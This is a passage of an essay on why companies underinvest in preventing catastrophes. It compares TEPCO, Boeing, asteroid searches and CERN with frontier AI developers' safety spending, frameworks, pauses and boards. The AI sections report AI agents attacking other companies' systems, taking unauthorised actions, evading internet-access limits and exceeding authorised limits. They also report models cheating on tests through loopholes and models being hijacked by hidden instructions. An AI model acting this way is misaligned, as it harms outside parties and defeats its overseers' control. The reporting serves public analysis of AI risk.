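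Japan's parliamentary commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident called it "manmade". It found that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami rising above the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. It also found that the regulator had let TEPCO delay its response. In 2012 TEPCO's own reform team wrote that managers had feared that stronger safety measures would alarm the public and that the company might have to shut the plant until those measures were ready.

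In the executives' defence, experts disagreed about the government panel's warning, because nobody had recorded a large earthquake on that part of the trench. Japanese courts have acquitted the executives of criminal negligence. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen in damages, but an appeal court reversed the order in 2025. The real earthquake was much larger than the one in the 2008 calculation, and the Supreme Court found in 2022 that a sea wall designed for the predicted wave would probably not have stopped the actual one. Watertight rooms and generators on higher ground might have done more and would have cost less.

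### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing launched a new version of its 737, the MAX, months after its rival Airbus began selling a more efficient model. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to lift it. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

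In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous.

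Boeing was hurrying to catch up with Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by $1 million if regulators required such training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so $150 million was at stake with one customer. Anything that drew attention to MCAS might have led regulators to require the training.

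Those regulators relied heavily on Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. That year Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not know. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise.

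After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after that analysis. The eventual fix made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could activate, and the FAA required simulator training after all.

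### Misjudgement, self-interest or divided responsibility?

Self-interest could explain all three cases, since each company had a financial reason to delay or do nothing. A better test is whether the precaution would have been worthwhile for the company itself, given what its people knew. If not, the company calculated correctly, and the problem is that other people bore the harm. If the precaution would have been worthwhile, the company failed by its own standards because of a fault in its judgement or in how it divided responsibility.

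By this test DuPont acted in its own interest, if Shapira and Zingales are right about the odds, but TEPCO did not. Before the accident TEPCO's shares were worth roughly 3 trillion yen, and they lost most of their value within weeks. Precautions that cost 50 billion yen and prevented that loss would have been worth buying if the chance of a flood was more than about 1.7%. The government panel's figure of 6% over 30 years would give 3% even if the plant had only 15 years left to run. Shareholders would have gained from the precautions, so the executives' decision makes sense only if they thought the panel was probably wrong. A long record without a large tsunami made that easier to believe, just as safe flights had reassured NASA about the shuttle's seals.

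Boeing also harmed itself, since the crashes cost it about $20 billion. Having MCAS compare the two sensors would have been cheap, but it might have led to expensive training. If the training had put only the $150 million from Southwest at risk, the change would have been worthwhile for any crash risk above 0.75%. If every customer had demanded the same discount on some 5,000 aircraft, the cost would have been $5 billion and the threshold 25%. The FAA's later estimate implies that a fatal crash was almost certain, so the change would have been worthwhile even at the higher cost.

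People at Boeing had much of the information they needed, but it was scattered. One person knew about the simulator test, another had asked about the sensor, others had made the software more powerful, and the officials who were meant to consider all this together did not have all the information. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents. There was also deception at Boeing. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

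The comparisons between firms fit this classification less neatly. Cohn and Wardlaw describe firms that need cash now and so may turn down safety investments that would pay for themselves. Caskey and Ozel think managers overlook safety when a profit target is close. Both explanations suggest that firms do less for safety than their own long-term interests require. The mines' behaviour looks more like a correct calculation, since stopping work does cost more when metal is valuable.

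The cases of TEPCO and Boeing show that the prospect of ruin is not enough to make a company careful. Both had a great deal to lose and lost it. The leaders who made the decisions either doubted the danger or never saw the evidence for it in one place, so they were not weighing a known risk of ruin against the savings.

### From bounded harms to existential ones

Injuries, air crashes and even nuclear meltdowns leave most people alive. They also happen repeatedly, insurers will cover much of the loss, survivors can sue, and regulators can punish the organisations responsible. None of this is true of an existential catastrophe, so evidence from hazardous industries could mislead in either direction about how much organisations will invest in preventing one.

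The record of hazardous industries could understate the neglect of existential risk. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries rose less where they cost companies more, and American parent companies allowed more pollution after the Supreme Court reduced their liability. Companies would not face the threat of such costs for causing human extinction. The plant owners Hausman studied had also seen regulators shut reactors for lesser failures, whereas an existential hazard might come without smaller incidents to warn of it.

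People may also fail to learn from disasters that happen elsewhere. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes in *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* that experts abroad commonly respond to a nuclear accident by saying "we don't build our reactors that way". A company working on a new technology could say the same about every precedent, and would often be right about the details.

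But the record could overstate the neglect. A company that accepts a few more injuries to meet a profit target has shown that it will trade a small loss for a small gain, not that it would risk losing everything. Even a sensible level of precaution allows some injuries, but hardly anyone would accept extinction. The executives who approved DuPont's emissions could expect to keep their jobs and retire before the lawsuits arrived. They could not have been so relaxed about a danger that might kill them and their families within a few years. A threat to everyone would probably also attract more government attention than chemical waste in one river valley, if the company did not control the evidence.

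These considerations apply to different causes of underinvestment, so they do not simply cancel out. Fear of death mainly counters self-interest like DuPont's, in which people know about a danger and accept it because others will suffer. It does little about misjudgement, since people do not fear a danger they consider unlikely. It also does little about divided responsibility, because everyone can fear a disaster and still believe that preventing it is somebody else's job. Boeing's staff flew on the company's aircraft, and sharing the risk in this way did not prevent its safety failures.

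So with an existential hazard, failures like those at TEPCO and Boeing are more likely than one like DuPont's. The exception is a hazard so slow that the decision-makers can expect to be retired or dead before the harm comes. They would then be in much the same position as the DuPont executives who met in 1984.

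## What precautions have frontier AI developers taken?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, talk openly about the dangers of their technology, whereas DuPont's executives kept quiet about a danger unknown to their neighbours. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people could lose control of AI systems, and that a commercial race to the bottom increases this risk.

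Frontier AI developers are the companies closest to the organisation Bostrom imagined. They are trying to build systems that can do most economically valuable tasks, and they know about the danger. If they still take too little precaution, the reason must be that they underestimate the danger, give too little weight to other people's losses, or cannot act on what they believe.

### Staff, money and computing power

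Outsiders cannot tell how much these companies spend on preventing a catastrophe. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent nine developers a survey that asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people, who work on the safety of current products. OpenAI listed eight areas of research without saying how many people worked on them, and Anthropic replied that it had multiple teams.

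Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, inside and outside the AI companies. If each costs $1 million a year, the total is $600 million a year. Tom's Hardware reported that the four largest US technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. Worldwide spending on safety researchers would then be less than a tenth of a cent for every dollar of these four companies' capital spending.

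This comparison is crude because it leaves out the computing power that safety researchers use, which may cost more than their salaries, and because two of the four companies mainly rent computers to other developers. But even if the true cost of safety research were ten times as high, it would still be less than 1% of the capital spending. Jones's rough estimate of what the United States should spend, with the units corrected, was about $50 billion a year, or 7% of that capital spending.

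In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. The pledge did not cover computing power secured later, and OpenAI was growing quickly. If its computing power increased tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the total.

The team did not get that much, according to people who spoke to *Fortune* in May 2024 and said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month, writing that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the 20% as a commitment to safety efforts across the whole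 company. That made the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI could count ordinary product safety work towards it. Nobody outside the company could check whether the promise was kept.

The largest published sum now comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In its survey answers, OpenAI says the foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. OpenAI does not give the split between the two areas in its answer, so the amount for AI safety could range from a modest grant programme to the largest the field has had.

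Hardly any frontier AI developers publish how many people they have working on precautions, though a company that wanted outsiders to trust its precautions could easily do so. Low spending alone would not prove underinvestment.

### Grades for nine companies

The institute's Index is the most detailed public comparison of the developers' precautions. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and how it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Each area's score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

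| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

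The last column covers each company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems, and the safety research it does or supports. All of the top four companies are weakest in this area. The reviewers called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". They doubted two favoured methods, studying what happens inside a model and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, arguing that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

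NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, a French company that came last in the Index, told AFP that the Index does not suit its way of developing AI. The objection has some force, because Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, and a company cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers. Someone worried about catastrophe might reply that this is a reason to take more care before release. Mistral also did not answer the survey, and taking part is one of the Index's indicators.

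Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so it is partly grading companies on whether they agree with the institute. But only two of the 37 indicators have this problem, and the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator.

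A more serious limitation is that the Index mostly measures what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims, and that a company with poor disclosure looks much like one with poor precautions. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

In December 2026 a safety startup called Gray Swan published tests of the models themselves, and these ranked the companies differently from the Index. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often each model cheated by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than the 50.9% for a model from xAI, a company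 that fails the Index. However, two other Google models were the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in a document. (Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, though Gray Swan says it funds and controls these tests itself.) A company's rules and disclosures are evidently a loose guide to how its models behave, and neither the Index nor these tests can show how a much more powerful model would behave.

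OpenAI said in the survey that outside experts finished testing its model only after its own staff were already using it widely. That order is dangerous for a system that could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere, because the risk begins the day the company starts using it, though it matters little for a chatbot. OpenAI also acknowledged that internal use can itself become a risk. OpenAI has no written policy of telling the authorities if it finds that a model is too dangerous to release.

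### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A framework is hard to follow when doing so would let a less careful company take the lead.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less.

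That reasoning works for some harms but not for loss of control. If one company's model already gives out instructions for making a weapon, a second company that withholds them protects few people. But every additional system that might escape control adds a danger of its own.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It argued that the safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations used them.

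Anthropic had gone furthest in committing to precautions. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this pledge with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued.

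The race model partly supports Kaplan, since a careful leader that drops out can leave the race to a more reckless developer. But the new condition will rarely apply. Only one developer at a time can have a significant lead, so if every company adopted the same rule, it would bind at most one of them. It would bind none when the leading developers are level, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

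One can defend the change as honest, since a pledge that a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance. But the change also removes a reason for rivals to hold back. If waiting makes sense for each company only when the others wait too, one company's unconditional promise makes it safer for the next to promise the same. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Index's reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts" and said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally.

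The companies began to speak more favourably of slowing down while weakening their formal commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. The head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each of these offers applied only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or said what would start or end a pause.

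### The pauses of 2026

Some frontier AI developers have taken precautions before their competitors did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations during tests. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The table lists the main steps the two companies took over the next five months.

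| Step | What came before it | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | The July attack | Two weeks of that training, and a later start for its largest planned run |
| August: Anthropic pauses some training | The incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks of that training, and work on new product features |
| September: OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had evaded limits on its internet access | An open-ended amount of time |
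| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Bad results in internal tests | A public release planned for October |
| November: Anthropic delays its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic announced its own pause about two weeks later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal such a step. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

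If each engineer costs $1 million a year and was away for six weeks, Anthropic spent about $17 million on their time, which is a small sum by the industry's standards. The missing product features and lost training time probably cost much more, because they gave rivals a chance to catch up or pull ahead.

In its second, broader pause, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, and start again only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause came after something had gone wrong, but news agencies differ on what. The Press Trust of India points to an agent in a training run in September, while the Associated Press points to events earlier in the summer.

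The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI acted before the public could use the model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Pinker expects engineers to behave this way, testing a product and keeping it off the market if it fails. Customers would also have noticed this failure, and businesses do not want an AI system that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to hold the model back, alongside any concern about catastrophe.

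Holding back a flagship model seems to have done OpenAI limited commercial damage. Within two months, by mid-November, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new model roughly level with Anthropic's newest on one index of capability and slightly behind on another.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. This delay is the hardest to explain as a response to trouble. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted it. Anthropic moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to security and alignment. It also says it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which suggests that the delay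 was useful and that much security work had been left undone until then.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that. At about the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

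Part of this sacrifice also benefits Anthropic, because better security makes it harder to steal a trained model, and such a theft would be a commercial disaster as well as a danger to the public. But a company that cared only about profit would probably have done the security work during training, so the delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders place some value on safety beyond its effect on profits.

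None of these steps depended on a rival doing the same. Both companies therefore did more than their weakened promises required. The Index could not take all of this into account, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. The companies also reacted to their near misses differently from the students in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, who treated a near miss as a reason to take more risk.

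Amodei wrote that people could easily dismiss the July attack as one company's failure, but that every frontier AI developer should act as if it had happened to them. After nuclear accidents, foreign experts have tended to treat the accident as someone else's failure. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could cause catastrophic damage, and that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

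The timing of the three pauses in training is still a reason for concern, because they all followed incidents, some of which involved other people's systems. Slowing down after small failures gives little protection against a hazard that arrives without smaller failures first. The pauses were also partial. Axios wrote in September that "neither is stopping".

### Alone and together

In September Amodei proposed a plan he called "pacing the frontier". Companies would still train new models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. First, each developer would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, governments would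 seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

He says that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists the four areas he wants them to work on in that time: better day-to-day operations, alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and testing.

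This gives a rough way to measure how much rivalry holds Anthropic back, by comparing what it does alone with what it would like everyone to do:

| Precaution | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants from everyone | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to develop the next one | 14 days | 60–90 days | 16–23% |
| Extra time for safety work before models become critically capable | At least 6 weeks | 1–2 years | 6–12% |

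The second row makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because a delay by one company does not stop the others from reaching critical levels of capability first. The comparison also assumes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, means what he says. Executives risk little by asking for strict rules that may never pass, and a common limit would protect Anthropic's position as one of the leaders. But if he is sincere, he thinks the industry should carry these precautions several times as far as Anthropic does by itself. In that case, Anthropic knowingly underinvests relative to everyone's interests as he sees them, for the reason the race model predicts.

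In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the market can also push companies to take precautions. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He calls this a race to the top. It is plausible because AI researchers are scarce, and they bear little of the cost of a precaution but share the danger.

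The outside evaluators are a partial test of his claim. OpenAI soon promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and by November both companies had begun to admit evaluators, so one company's example influenced a rival. But Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company gives evaluators full employee-like access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and full access would be expensive and annoying. He also objects that Anthropic must stay near the front of the race to have this influence, which pushes the others to go faster. He regards even the best current practice as woefully inadequate, so he thinks the influence does not justify speeding up the race.

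Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be, or why Anthropic would find out in time if he were wrong. Without a stated test, the promise depends on the judgement of people who have spent years and billions of dollars acting on the belief that AI can be built safely.

People at several developers have also signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing requires little sacrifice, so the letter is weak evidence of what any company would give up. But it could still help if it makes each company more confident that the others would wait.

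An agreement on speed would also need a way to measure it. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity falls as models improve, so an agreement could limit how fast it falls. OpenAI published its own figures and called on other developers to do the same.

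ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent, because a developer that can see the danger in its own model and would suffer most of the damage will delay the model without any agreement. A developer does suffer most of the damage from a model that embarrasses it, but an existential catastrophe would fall almost entirely on people outside the company. Zuckerberg's view matters even if he is wrong, because the least worried developer can set the pace for all the others.

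### Who can overrule the managers?

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to change their own goals by giving power over each company to people who are supposed to protect everyone's interests.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. They have no financial stake in the company, so, like the engineer without shares in the earlier example, they have reason to want a great deal of precaution. However, they do not run the company, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without their consent.

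The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, perhaps because the trust is weak or because the trustees found the company's reasons convincing. The trust's position became more delicate in November 2026, when Anthropic offered shares to the public. Buyers could read about the trust beforehand, but many presumably want growth, and they can sell as soon as the company announces another delay.

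OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it created a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Many owned a stake in the company and would soon have a chance to sell some of it at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had not given safety as their reason, but the episode shows that a legal right to overrule managers gives a board little power when the staff can take their work to a competitor.

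A 2025 restructuring left OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide about safety and security, and a safety committee can stop a release. These powers are strong on paper, but most of the foundation's wealth, including most of the money behind its promised $25 billion, consists of OpenAI shares. A long delay that lowered the share price would also shrink the foundation's budget for medicine and AI safety. The foundation's directors could reasonably see a conflict between delaying a release for safety and funding that work, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake.

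At both companies, managers make the everyday decisions. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the risks of new models, and the Index recommends removing the leadership's power to override it. The institute could not work out which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so the company's precautions depend heavily on how dangerous he thinks AI is.

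A better-motivated board can correct indifference to risk, but it does much less to prevent misjudgement. Trustees who want to protect everyone still have to recognise a dangerous model, and most of what they know about the company's models comes from the managers they might need to overrule. Candid risk reports help, but the company writes those too. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy a Californian law and a separate policy for its own use. Outside evaluators could give trustees and directors a second source of information, if the companies let them see enough. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of December.

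## When have organisations taken adequate precautions, and why?

Organisations have sometimes paid to prevent disasters that nobody had experienced. An explanation of why capable organisations neglect such dangers should also fit these cases.

### The search for large asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could kill a large part of humanity, and astronomers think one hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. In 1994, the year fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue every object of that size that crosses the Earth's orbit. In 1998, NASA opened an office to coordinate the search, according to its inspector general's report, *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. The goal was to find at least 90% of these objects by 2008.

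The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that NASA was close to the goal by 2009. A space telescope then gave astronomers a better estimate of how many such objects exist. The Planetary Society's *WISE's near-Earth asteroid survey* puts the total at 981, of which astronomers had found 911, or 93%.

NASA's search for dangerous asteroids cost very little. Business Insider's *NASA Was Given $36 Million Extra To Find 90% Of Dangerous Asteroids* gives its 2009 budget as $4 million, less than half of what American agencies would pay to save one statistical life. If an impact every 500,000 years would kill one person in eight, the average toll would be 85 American deaths a year, a loss of $850 million at $10 million per death. Finding an asteroid decades ahead would give engineers time to push it off course. Even if they succeeded only one time in ten, the search would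 be worth many times what it cost.

In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder goal, to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The goal was harder because there are roughly 25,000 objects above that size, and a 140-metre asteroid reflects about a fiftieth as much light as one a kilometre wide. An asteroid of 140 metres could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity. A team working for NASA had recommended the search in 2003 and judged that its benefits would far exceed its cost. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reported that the budget had risen tenfold to $40 million, but that NASA had found only 10% of the objects. The inspector general blamed poor organisation and a lack of staff. By 2025 NASA had still found less than half of the objects.

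NASA did best at finding the asteroids that threaten the most people, which is the opposite of what one would expect if organisations neglected dangers because they were extreme. But these are also the largest asteroids, and so the easiest to see. NASA fell behind when the search became expensive, although the same government was still funding it.

### A safety review at CERN

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008, and both concluded that there was no danger.

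The reviewers argued mainly that similar collisions happen all the time in nature. Particles from space have struck the Earth for billions of years, some with far more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth is still here. This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a particle from space would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists then turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Many of these stars are very old, so black holes of this kind either do not form or do not grow dangerously.

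Michelangelo Mangano, one of the 2008 reviewers, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, and arguments sometimes contain mistakes. The full probability is

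P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, or 800 expected deaths. The physicists' calculated risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ adds practically nothing to this, and the total would be practically the same if they had calculated 10⁻²⁰.

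These numbers are only illustrative, but experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected the hydrogen bomb in their Castle Bravo test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

A second argument can help far more than refining the calculation. If it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, and its flaws are independent of those in the original argument, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The risk then drops to one in ten billion, or less than one expected death. CERN's arguments about the Earth and about dense stars are only partly independent, since both rely on what physicists know about particles from space.

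CERN's safety review was probably adequate, and it cost very little compared with the collider, which cost billions. But CERN chose the reviewers, and most of the 2008 report's writers worked there, although a panel of outside physicists endorsed it. Because the findings were reassuring, nobody found out whether CERN would have given up the collider if they had been alarming.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

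In 1986, two years after its executives decided against eliminating C8 emissions, DuPont began to support limits on CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It was the world's largest producer of them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In a later position statement, DuPont called this a hypothesis and stressed how much research it had sponsored. The United States soon restricted CFCs in spray cans, but DuPont opposed broader limits for years.

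In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont supported international limits the next year, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production by the end of the century. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont refused to stop making CFCs in March 1988, then announced three weeks later that it would stop as substitutes became available. Between the refusal and the announcement, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the Northern Hemisphere too. After this announcement, DuPont lobbied for a stronger treaty (Smith 1998).

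Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs out of economic interest, under the added pressure of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a limit would create a market for more profitable chemicals that only a few companies could make. DuPont had investigated substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal and cheap.

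DuPont's support had limits. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. Rich countries ended nearly all production by January 1996 without such disruption. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, criticised the company for promising to stop selling CFCs only in developed countries.

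Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and gives much of the credit to later revisions. Every country has now joined the treaty. In 2023 a UN-backed panel of scientists expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

DuPont had the same motive with CFCs as with C8, but this time it could not control the evidence, because government scientists could measure ozone themselves. A treaty would also hold DuPont's competitors to the same limits. DuPont still took 12 years to change its position, so its precaution came late when judged by everyone's interests.

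### Nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. It started with an annual budget of $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, or about $160,000 for each reactor then running. At that budget, INPO would pay for itself if it prevented one accident like Three Mile Island every 90 years.

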